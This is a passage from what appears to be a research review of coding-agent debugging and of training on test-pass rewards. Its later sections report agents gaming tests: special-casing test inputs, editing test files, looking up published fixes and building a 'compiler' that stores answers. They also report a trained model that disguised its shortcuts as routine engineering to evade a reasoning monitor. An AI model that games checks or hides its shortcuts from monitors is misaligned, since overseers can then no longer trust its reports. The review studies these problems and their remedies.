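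The comparison measures how well these two models use a debugger, not how useful a debugger could be. Models have probably seen far more shell sessions than debugger sessions in training, and the comparison doesn't test whether training can close that gap.

The newest models often don't need to run short programs at all. Daxerer and colleagues planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles, most of them under 25 lines long. They also rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that kept its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops. The agents had to name the faulty line, not repair it. The table shows the share they found in the rewritten programs:

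| Model | Code only | Tools optional | Instructed to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

When tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They more often wrote a short script that called the program and printed the result. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of runs, yet it gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 when Daxerer and colleagues told it to gather runtime evidence. It used about 3,300 tokens per run without that instruction and 55,000 with it.

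Running the program helped most where the code was hard to read. In the programs with restructured loops and conditions, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 made about 70% of their new mistakes by picking a condition with a double negation as the fault, when it was confusing but correct. Running the program once can show what such a condition does. However, these puzzles are far easier to debug than a repository, because each came with an exact description of the intended behaviour and the agents were told that there was exactly one fault.

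### Making the agent investigate before it edits

*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) found that agents given a debugger largely ignored it, and therefore provided access to it through a helper agent. The main agent supplies a failing test and asks a question in ordinary language, such as why a condition is true. The helper, which cannot edit files, sets breakpoints, inspects variables and returns an answer with the values it saw.

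One example comes from Faker, a library that generates made-up data. A user asked for a random date up to a week ago, and the program crashed. The ordinary agent added print statements and changed code, then rewrote the unit test and submitted a wrong fix. With the helper, the agent learned that a function meant to return the current time was returning 1 January 1970. A week before that date is a negative number in the computer's clock, which caused the crash.

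Garg and Huang tested several arrangements on 186 Java bugs. In the last one, the main agent could not edit any file until it had called the helper.

| Arrangement | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools given to the main agent | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Helper agent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Helper agent, no edits before first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

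The edit lock raised the share of runs that used the helper from 64–70% to about 99%, and most of the gain came with the lock. On 400 Python tasks without the lock, GPT-5 called the helper in 61% of runs and gained five points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it in 8% and gained less than one point.

But the lock makes the agent both use a debugger and gather information before it changes any code. Garg and Huang did not test an agent without a debugger that had to run the failing test or read its output before editing. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debugger and how much from gathering information first.

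Some of the smaller differences are also uncertain because they come from single runs. Bad debugging cannot explain most of Sonnet's drop to 64.5%, because the main agent called the debugger tools in only 17 runs, apparently Sonnet's, and solved 14 of those tasks. Either the extra tools distracted it in the other runs or the drop is partly chance. In Magnuson and colleagues' pilot, an agent with a similar helper resolved fewer tasks than the plain shell agent did, whichever of the two models was used.

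Garg and Huang inspected 50 failed runs in which GPT-5 had used the helper. In 17, the helper answered correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix. The professionals in Böhme and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. In another 18, the debugging session never started properly, often because the project did not build.

### Giving the agent a diagnosis

An agent could also skip the investigation and receive its results. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a tool called FORECAST that compares failing and passing test runs. (Zeller is one of its authors.) It uses no language model and works in four steps:

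1. Run the failing tests, and passing tests that use some of the same code. Record which conditions hold, how values compare, where data goes and which functions run.
2. Merge all the runs into one tree of function calls.
3. At each function, pick the condition that best separates the failing runs from the passing ones.
4. Put up to ten of these conditions in the order in which they occur, and add the list to the bug report.

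A function that should return the middle of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, shows what this adds to a list of suspicious lines. One line wrongly returns *y*. A passing test also runs that line, so its location alone does not explain the failure. The failing run reaches the line with *y* smaller than *x*, while the passing run reaches it with the two equal.

To choose a condition, FORECAST uses a standard measure of correlation:

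> (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the observations from failing runs in which the condition holds, and FN counts those in which it does not. FP and TN are the corresponding counts for passing runs. A score of 1 means the condition holds in every observation from failing runs and in none from passing runs. In 274 of 300 tasks, at least one condition scored 1. This result is less impressive because the typical task had only one failing test, and an accidental feature of that test could also score 1.

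Smytzek and colleagues tested the diagnoses with five agents on SWE-bench Lite. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 70.9% of the tasks with the diagnosis and 48.5% without it. Agents using the open-weight model Qwen3.5 resolved 56.1% with it and 31.2% without it. Every agent improved with both models. When AutoCodeRover, one of the five, used Haiku, the diagnosis raised the share of its patches that resolved the issue from 61% to 78%. It submitted fewer patches with the diagnosis, so the share of all issues it resolved rose less, from 59.7% to 70.0%.

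These gains are surprising because many of the diagnoses did not contain the cause. The researchers inspected the chains for two samples of 50 resolved tasks and found that about half contained nothing close to the fault. Across the whole benchmark, Haiku gained 23.7 points when the chain included a file that the developers had changed and 20.7 points when it did not.

Smytzek and colleagues replaced the chain with other information to find out what the agents were using. They tested Qwen3.5 with two agents: mini-SWE-agent, which sees only the bug report and the code, and RepairAgent, which can run the developers' tests.

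| Added information | mini-SWE-agent: tasks resolved | RepairAgent: tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of three runs) | 118 | 52 |
| Chain from a different issue | 119 | 54 |
| Locations from the chain, without conditions or values | 125 | 66 |
| Ranking of suspicious functions | 126 | – |
| Chain in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| Full chain (average of three runs) | 198 | 173 |
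| Full chain, failing tests and their output | 234 | – |

The chain from a different issue was about as long as the real one and looked just as convincing, but it had no effect. So the gain did not come from a longer prompt or a general reminder to think about causes. Locations helped little, so it came mainly from the conditions and values, especially in the right order. A chain can show which code the failing test runs and what is unusual about the values there, even if the fault is somewhere else. That narrows the search, but it isn't a diagnosis in Zeller's sense. FORECAST never changes a value during a run to see whether the failure disappears, so it can't distinguish a cause from a side effect.

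Some of the gain comes from information that agents would not normally have. FORECAST built the chains from the developers' tests, which also decide whether a task counts as resolved. For mini-SWE-agent, seeing those tests and their output produced 40% of the gain. RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover improved even though they could already run the tests, so access to the tests does not explain all of the gain. But an agent working from an ordinary bug report would first have to write a failing test. If that test ran only `find -mtime -2`, the chain would contain nothing about the plus sign. Smytzek and colleagues did not try chains based on tests written by agents.

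There is also no sign that the diagnosis makes a passing patch more likely to be correct. One of the researchers compared the patches in the two samples with the developers' repairs and judged 43 of 50 correct in one sample and 45 of 50 in the other. For 30 of the tasks, mini-SWE-agent had also produced passing patches without the diagnosis. On those tasks, 24 of its patches were correct with the diagnosis and 25 without it. For RepairAgent, there were 26 such tasks, with 24 correct patches with the diagnosis and 22 without it. The samples are small and the researcher knew which patches were which, but the share of wrong patches, 10% to 14%, is close to the estimates for SWE-bench in general.

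### Telling the agent to form hypotheses

Unlike AutoSD's prompt, the debuggers, function summaries and cause chains tested above do not require an agent to state a hypothesis and try to refute it. CogniGent, the system in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026), comes closer, although it only finds faulty code and does not repair it. For each of about ten candidate functions, a model writes a hypothesis about how that function could cause the reported failure. Other agents then follow the function calls from there and turn back when the code fits the symptoms less well. A final agent scores how well the code supports each hypothesis.

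In one bug from the database HBase, a temporary backup remained after the program had successfully restored a table from it. The code has a call that deletes the backup, but the program raises an error after the restoration and leaves the function before reaching that call. CogniGent ranked the faulty function first, while a text search for words from the bug report ranked it 87th.

Samir and Rahman tested the system on 591 bug reports from Java projects, removing its stages one at a time. They scored it by mean average precision, which rises to a maximum of 1 as the faulty functions appear nearer the top of the list.

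| Version | Score for finding functions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.226 |
| Without the final scoring | 0.216 |
| Without cleaning up the bug report | 0.212 |
| Without hypotheses | 0.195 |
| Without filtering the candidates | 0.189 |
| Without following the calls | 0.183 |

Removing the hypotheses lowered CogniGent's score by about 14%, but removing the filter that discards irrelevant functions lowered it slightly more. Each removal also reduced the amount of work the model did, and no version replaced the hypotheses with an equal amount of other work. CogniGent tests its hypotheses only by reading code. The evidence against a hypothesis is a lower confidence score from the model, which can misread the code when testing a hypothesis as well as when forming one.

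Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, ran a stricter test of the procedure on a different kind of task: inventing an algorithm that finds recurring patterns in DNA. In each round, the agent stated a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, wrote the code, ran it and filled in a worksheet comparing the result with the prediction. The resulting algorithm beat a standard tool, averaging 0.842 against 0.803, and ran 11 times as fast. Judging by its records, the system seemed to be following the scientific method.

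Smith then removed parts of the procedure and compared ten versions with independent sampling, a much simpler method that asks the same model for many separate solutions and keeps the best. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat it. The full procedure scored lower than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had no worksheet and showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith reports that enforcing the steps made the agent's work look more coherent but gave worse results than this minimal loop.

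Smith's agent was searching for algorithms, not repairing bugs. It could score any number of candidates and keep the best, so it did not need to know why one worked. An agent repairing a bug usually has no such score, because the tests that decide the result are hidden. A bug also has a cause to find, and one observation can rule out a whole group of possible repairs. A procedure that doesn't improve the search for a high score could therefore still help with diagnosis. But Smith's result is a good reason not to treat a neatly completed worksheet as evidence that the procedure is helping.

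### Information, computation or hypotheses?

Extra computation can improve results without any better understanding of the fault. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, built a system that repeatedly adds print statements to faulty code, analyses the output and edits the code. They credit the repetition alone with a 65.61% relative gain in accuracy. In Magnuson and colleagues' study, a second attempt with the shell raised the share of tasks solved at least once by six percentage points with Nemotron and eight with GPT-OSS, although someone would still have to pick the right patch.

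To judge a debugging aid fairly, we therefore have to consider the resources it uses. Resource use below is in dollars for Xiang and colleagues' agents and in tokens for the others.

| Change | Model | Gain in points | Change in model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pdb` | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8 | +59% |
| Function summaries | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.8 | +25% |
| Helper agent with edit lock | GPT-5 | 12.9 | +187% |
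| Helper agent with edit lock | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8 | +13% |
| Cause chains, average of five agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | −41% |

GPT-5's gain could come largely from extra computation, because the agent used almost three times as many tokens. Garg and Huang did not compare it with three ordinary attempts. Computation is a poor explanation for the other large gains. `pdb` cost more than the function summaries and achieved much less, and the agents with cause chains used fewer tokens than those without. (FORECAST itself takes a median of 40 minutes of computer time per bug, but no tokens.)

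Runtime information is the best-supported explanation for better repair, provided it is specific to the failure and easy to use. The strongest evidence is Smytzek and colleagues' substitutions, because they changed only the content of the diagnosis. Xiang and colleagues' comparison also supports this explanation. An agent could have used `pdb` to get everything in the function summaries, but it would have needed many more commands.

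It is still unclear whether testing hypotheses makes agents repair better. Smytzek and colleagues suggest that RepairAgent gained most because it states and revises hypotheses. With Haiku and the diagnosis, it resolved 89.3% of tasks, more than any other agent, but it could also run the tests that decided its score. With Qwen3.5, it resolved fewer tasks than mini-SWE-agent, which has no hypothesis procedure. Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment with human programmers doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses that helped.

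A direct test would compare two groups of agent runs with the same tools, information about the failure and token budget. In one group only, the agent would have to write down before each observation what result would prove its current hypothesis wrong. None of these studies made that comparison on repair tasks.

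## What does a reward for passing tests teach an agent?

Rewarding agents for passing tests during training helps them resolve more tasks, in some experiments about twice as many. But a correct repair, a lucky guess and a patch that games the tests all get the same reward, so training reinforces all three. What an agent learns therefore depends on how easily a wrong patch can pass the tests in its training tasks.

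### From test results to a training signal

An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, which for coding agents usually means whether the hidden tests pass. The standard way to train on it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works for repair agents:

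1. The agent makes several separate attempts at the same task. Golubev and colleagues used ten.
2. The hidden tests run on each patch. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in the others becomes less likely.

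Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

> advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent makes six attempts to fix the `find` bug, the tests cover only `-2`, and two patches pass. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each passing patch then gets (1 − 0.33) ÷ 0.47, or about +1.41, and each failing patch gets (0 − 0.33) ÷ 0.47, or about −0.71.

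| Attempt | Tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the moved pointer and repairs it for every form | pass | +1.41 |
| Adds a special case for the input in the test | pass | +1.41 |
| Finds the moved pointer but makes a slip in the edit | fail | −0.71 |
| Three attempts that edit the wrong function | fail | −0.71 each |

Training reinforces the special case as strongly as the correct repair. It also discourages the correct diagnosis in the third attempt as strongly as the edits to the wrong function, because every step of an attempt shares one advantage. Over thousands of tasks, training should still favor sound diagnoses, since they lead to passing patches more often than guesses do. This is the main argument for outcome rewards, but it fails wherever a shortcut passes the tests more reliably than a correct repair.

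Because each attempt is compared with the others in its group, the model learns nothing from a task if all six attempts pass or all six fail, since every advantage is then zero. A pass also earns a larger advantage when passes are rarer, and a single pass among six attempts gets +2.24. So training reinforces a shortcut especially strongly when it passes the tests on a hard task, where honest attempts seldom succeed.

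### What agents have gained

Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that resolved 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first trained it to imitate its own successful attempts, which raised the score to 20%. Much of that gain came from learning to write commands in the right format, which the original model often failed to do, rather than from better debugging. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39%. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts also rose, from 43% to 58%, so it was solving some tasks that it had previously failed in all ten attempts.

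Later agents score higher. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports 61.4% on the same benchmark for a model less than half that size, trained first by supervised learning and then by reinforcement learning. It lists two other models the same size as its own, trained by reinforcement learning alone, at 39.4% and 42.2%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CodeMidas* that the gains can carry over to other kinds of work. They made 5,545 training tasks by removing a working feature from an existing program and asking the agent to rebuild it. Trained with only a pass-or-fail reward, the model MiMo-V2.5 improved on all five outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, which includes issue repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on a set of command-line tasks.

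During this training, the agent also began to explore more of the code and check its work in more varied ways, although it was not directly rewarded for either. An outcome reward can therefore encourage some of what good debuggers do. It is less clear that the agent learned to diagnose faults, since rebuilding a missing feature does not involve finding one, and an agent can explore more code without testing a hypothesis about it.

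### Rewards for honest mistakes

A wrong patch that passes the tests isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat. The professionals in Böhme and colleagues' study submitted about a hundred such patches. In training, a patch like this earns the full reward, while a correct patch that fails a badly written test earns nothing.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests reject correct repairs and accept wrong ones in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two language models examined every check in the tests, and the researchers counted an error only when running code confirmed it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct repair. Of 1,854 passing patches by a small model, 26.1% were wrong because they broke existing behaviour. That figure excludes repairs that were merely incomplete.

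One task from the data library pandas requires a warning about an outdated feature but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test accepts only the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. The sentence was not in the issue, so the model must have memorized it or matched it by luck. Giving those two patches a higher reward favors recall, which a test of debugging skill should exclude.

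Many developers filter their tasks by dropping those the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues compared this filter with a full audit. They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of several sets of 512 tasks, then tested it on projects outside the training data.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
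| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The simple filter removes tasks that the model never solves. These tasks did little harm, even though 74% of them had a test that rejected correct repairs, because every advantage is zero when every attempt fails. Flawed tests do more harm in tasks that the model sometimes solves, where they determine which attempts are rewarded, and the filter keeps those tasks. The audit did better than the filter, although its gains over the original tasks are small and individual runs overlap.

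The extra tests in the last row caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed. Training against them hardly changed the model, which passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs that allowed a comparison. When the model trained without the extra tests, the share of its passing patches that they would have rejected stayed near 19% throughout. In this experiment, at least, rewarding passes made honest mistakes neither more nor less common. The benchmark scores could not have shown an improvement, because the benchmarks' own tests accept the same kinds of wrong patch.

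### Gaming the tests

Test gaming means passing the tests without doing the task. Agents do this by altering the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, interfering with how the tests compare results, or looking up the published fix. Researchers usually call it reward hacking, a broader term for raising a score in a way its designers did not intend.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents game tests by giving them tasks that nobody can pass honestly. The researchers changed the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the issue, let the agents see the tests, and told the agents to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass broke the instructions. When the tests required two different results for the same input, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. When the researchers changed only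 one expected value, GPT-5 passed 76%.

These rates depend heavily on what the agent is told. On a set of short programming puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving the agent a formal way to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Some of the passes may also have come from misunderstanding the task. Claude Opus 4.1 gave backward compatibility as the reason for one of them, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misread the task. The agent that added an outdated colon to `lkml` had faced a similar conflict between old tests and correct code.

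*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave three commercial agents with models from 2025 a set of 154 hard programming puzzles, in folders where they could read and edit the tests. The agents could game the tests but didn't need to. Nine of the puzzles had tests that were faulty or rejected some valid answers.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
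|---|---|---|---|
| *145 sound puzzles* | | | |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a rough rule that fits many cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| *9 faulty puzzles* | | | |
| Special-cased the tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Agents rarely gamed the tests in a clear way when an honest solution could pass, but often did when it could not. The sample was only nine puzzles, but the pattern fits the high rates in *ImpossibleBench*. The rough rules are harder to classify, because a program that handles small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones may be an attempt to fool the tests or the best the agent could do. Gabor and colleagues later ran newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common harness. They found no overall trend in gaming over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models.

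They also compared ways of detecting gaming. Tests the agent had never seen flagged four honest solutions that had missed one case, and passed three of Claude Code's rough rules. Language models acting as judges did better, and two of them made no errors on the sound puzzles. The sample contained only 12 instances of gaming, and people mainly reviewed solutions that a detector had already flagged, so the number that every detector missed is unknown. Judges have more trouble with larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

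*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger jobs, such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel from scratch. The agent could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the features in ways that the specification already required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

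Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but most of it came from features that did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not use columns produced by joining two tables. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme case, Codex produced a "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests, scoring 97% on those and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

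Adding more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

### How training can spread gaming

These benchmarks measure finished models, so they do not show whether the reward taught the models to game tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and treats the difference as suggestive evidence from a single model family.

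Experiments that follow a model through training provide more direct evidence. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training raised the share of answers accepted by an automatic checker from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. But more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training began, so the experiment shows how gaming the checker spreads but not how it starts.

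In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a small model on 256 coding tasks whose tests had various weaknesses. The model rarely gamed the tests in the first 50 rounds. The rate then climbed steeply, reaching about two thirds of attempts in the last ten of the 160 rounds. On new tasks with similar weaknesses, the model gamed the tests in 83% of its attempts. It solved 9.5% without gaming, compared with 9.1% before training, so training had taught it little besides gaming. Gaming appeared 2.4 times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, as expected if rare passes get the largest advantages.

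The researchers had first trained the model on 3,000 examples of gaming and 8,000 honest ones, which made the shortcuts easier to discover. A model without that training might take longer to discover them, or might never do so.

### Remedies and their costs

In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut gaming almost to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, because agents could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, but it did not stop agents from special-casing the test inputs.

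Hidden tests do not stop an agent from looking up the answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, examined runs by a model called Qwen-Turbo. Attempts that tampered with tests or the grading program passed less often than average, so tampering brought no advantage. Attempts that retrieved the published solution passed 72% of the time, against 60% overall. They made up only 4% of the runs, but GRPO strengthens behavior that passes more often than honest work.

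The Qwen Team then added a monitor that reads each run and penalises suspicious access to information. The table compares the results on SWE-bench Verified of training with and without it:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without flagged behaviour | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passed with flagged behaviour | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| All passes | 77.8% | 65.7% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores 12 points higher on the ordinary measure but does far worse on clean passes. However, training and evaluation used similar monitoring rules to define a clean pass, so an agent that had learned to avoid the monitor would also look clean. The Qwen Team tried to limit this problem by regularly having another agent search for new shortcuts, which the team then added to the rules.

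Xiaomi's developers describe a similar approach in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They removed leaked solutions from the training tasks, had an agent search for remaining loopholes until it found none, and gave no reward for confirmed gaming, which stayed below 2% of runs throughout training. They also found that agents trained only to pass tests increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and made broader edits than the task required.

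Lu and colleagues compared several remedies using the same small model. Their method repairs the tests during training. When an attempt passes, a detector checks how the code runs for evidence of gaming, without reading the model's reasoning. If it finds any, the attempt keeps its reward, but another model writes a repair for the weakness in the tests. The repair takes effect only if it leaves the task and its scored checks intact, makes the gamed solution fail, and lets a known good solution pass. The method then applies it to similar tasks.

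| Remedy | Gamed attempts in training | Gamed attempts on new tasks | New tasks solved honestly in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalise suspicious reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Remove tasks where gaming appears | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Penalise attempts that the detector flags | 0.1% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Ignore attempts that the detector flags | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
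| Repair tests before training, copying repairs to similar tasks | 0.1% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair tests during training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

Penalising suspicious reasoning taught the model to describe its shortcuts as routine engineering, and the monitor's detection rate fell below 1%. Removing flagged tasks also failed, because a detector that sometimes raises false alarms will eventually flag nearly every task. By round 55, only five of the 256 tasks were left.

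The other penalty did stop gaming, but it also cancelled the rewards of more than ten times as many valid solutions as gamed ones, because the detector mistook slow, correct programs for exploits. Ignoring flagged attempts avoided penalizing valid solutions but left 18% of the groups with nothing to learn from. Two runs that repaired the tests instead had 448 false alarms, but the three conditions rejected every resulting repair, so no valid solution lost its reward.

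The gap between the four remedies that worked and the two that failed is much larger than the differences among the four. Repair during training had the best result, but each figure comes from one training run and the margins of error overlap. The experiment also used a small model that edited each program in a single step, so the ranking may differ for full coding agents.

The timing of test repairs has a clearer effect. Lu and colleagues also began repairing tests after a model had already learned to game them. Within two rounds, gaming on the repaired training tasks fell from 88% to zero, but on new tasks with unrepaired tests, the model still gamed the tests in 86% of its attempts.

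Some tasks had too few tests, though they had no loopholes to close. One task was to compute a number from an input *a*, and its two examples used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model returned 1 for every input of the same form, which is wrong for 15. The reward is the same whether the model was gaming the tests or generalising too hastily. Lu and colleagues' program looked for inputs on which passing attempts gave different outputs and turned them into new tests, taking the right answers from a reference solution. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues' extra tests had no comparable effect, perhaps because they covered little more than a quarter of the tasks and missed most of the wrong patches.

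## Does training on execution feedback or on debugging steps teach diagnosis?

Models trained with execution feedback get better at correcting code after a failed run, and they use that feedback to do so. It is less clear whether they learn which evidence to look for. Rewards for debugging steps could teach this, but most that developers have tried measure surface features of a run, and the results are mixed. Training a model to predict what a program will do improves its predictions, but the main example's developers have not tested whether it helps with repair.

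Execution feedback, step rewards and execution prediction are easy to confuse because all three involve running code. Execution feedback is output that the model reads during a run. A step reward is a number that the training program assigns to an intermediate action, such as opening a file. In execution prediction, the model learns to predict what code does when it runs.

### Learning from failed runs

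Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained two Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems. Each attempt went as follows:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The training program runs it on the public tests, of which there is typically only one. After a failure, the model reads the input with the expected and actual output, or an error message.
3. The model tries again, writing up to three programs in all.
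4. The reward is 1 if the last program passes every test, including hidden ones, and −1 if it doesn't. A reply without valid code costs 0.2.

In one problem, the model had to find the largest possible remainder when dividing numbers in a given range. Its first program printed 13 where the answer was 12. Its second tried every divisor and ran out of time. After receiving the timeout message, it wrote a third that used a formula and was correct and fast.

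The table shows the share of test problems the model solved with a budget of three programs, written either separately or one after another with feedback.

| Model | Separate programs | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback made almost no difference, and the models often submitted the same program again. After training, feedback raised the small model's score by six points and the large model's by ten. The small model got slightly worse at writing separate programs, so all of its gain came from revising earlier attempts.

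To check whether the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with the results of a wrong program for a different problem. The trained models then repaired fewer programs and solved fewer problems in a single run, and the drop in problems solved was larger when each run allowed more attempts. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded hardly changed. Real feedback therefore helps the models choose the right repair, while without it they try a series of different programs. Feedback also mattered during training, as a small model trained without it solved only 10.9% of the problems.

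This is good evidence that the model's next step depends on what it has observed. But the model never had to decide what to observe, because the training program always chose the test and supplied the right answer. The model was also correcting its own short programs, not looking for a fault in a large project.

*Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* (2026), a personal project, gave a model more choice. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to debug programs in a small invented language for querying tables. It saw the faulty program and the expected output, and had eight turns in which to run code, inspect tables, read documentation and submit a fix. Only a correct fix earned a reward. The table shows the share of bugs fixed on databases that were absent from training:

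| Training | One simple fault | Fault earlier than the symptom | Several faults, intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 50.5% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model | 56.3% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 54.0% | 14.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 70.5% | 28.2% |

The model got much better at repairing faults whose symptoms appear elsewhere, but it did not become more methodical. The version trained only to imitate a stronger model still inspected tables before editing, but reinforcement learning largely removed this habit. In one task, the program joined two tables on the wrong column. The fully trained model inspected nothing and ran one altered program after another until an error message showed that the column did not exist in the second table. It then made the right fix. This strategy was reasonable because the model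 could compare every result with the expected output. An agent working from a bug report often has no expected output to compare against.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern. They placed a model at the same points in programming tasks before and after training by GRPO, the method described in the previous section, and scored the next program by the share of unit tests it passed. The trained model did better at only 46.8% of these points. When the researchers inserted a wrong step just beforehand, it did better at 67.3%. From those points it went on to solve 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. Its overall advantage shrank when it had few turns, as one would expect if training mainly teaches recovery from mistakes. (The scoring gives no credit for a program that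 fails but reveals something useful, so it can't show whether the model ran better experiments.)

Training on larger projects may encourage more investigation. Ye and colleagues trained an agent to rebuild missing features. Between early and late training, the number of different reads and searches per run before its first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, and the number of different checks after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. On a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, exploration rose by a similar amount, but final checks rose only from 0.80 to 0.96 per run.

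Ye and colleagues compared runs on the same task at the same stage of training. Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own check passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Cuadron and Gupta found the opposite association, which the difficulty of the requests may explain. Differences between tasks can't explain Ye and colleagues' result, but an agent may also be more likely to write a check when the run is already going well. In the same comparison, runs with more exploration had no clear advantage (0.7 points, interval −1.9 to 3.7).

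### How developers score the steps of a run

Unlike an outcome reward, step rewards could credit a correct diagnosis even when an editing mistake makes the patch fail, as long as they give high scores to the steps that matter.

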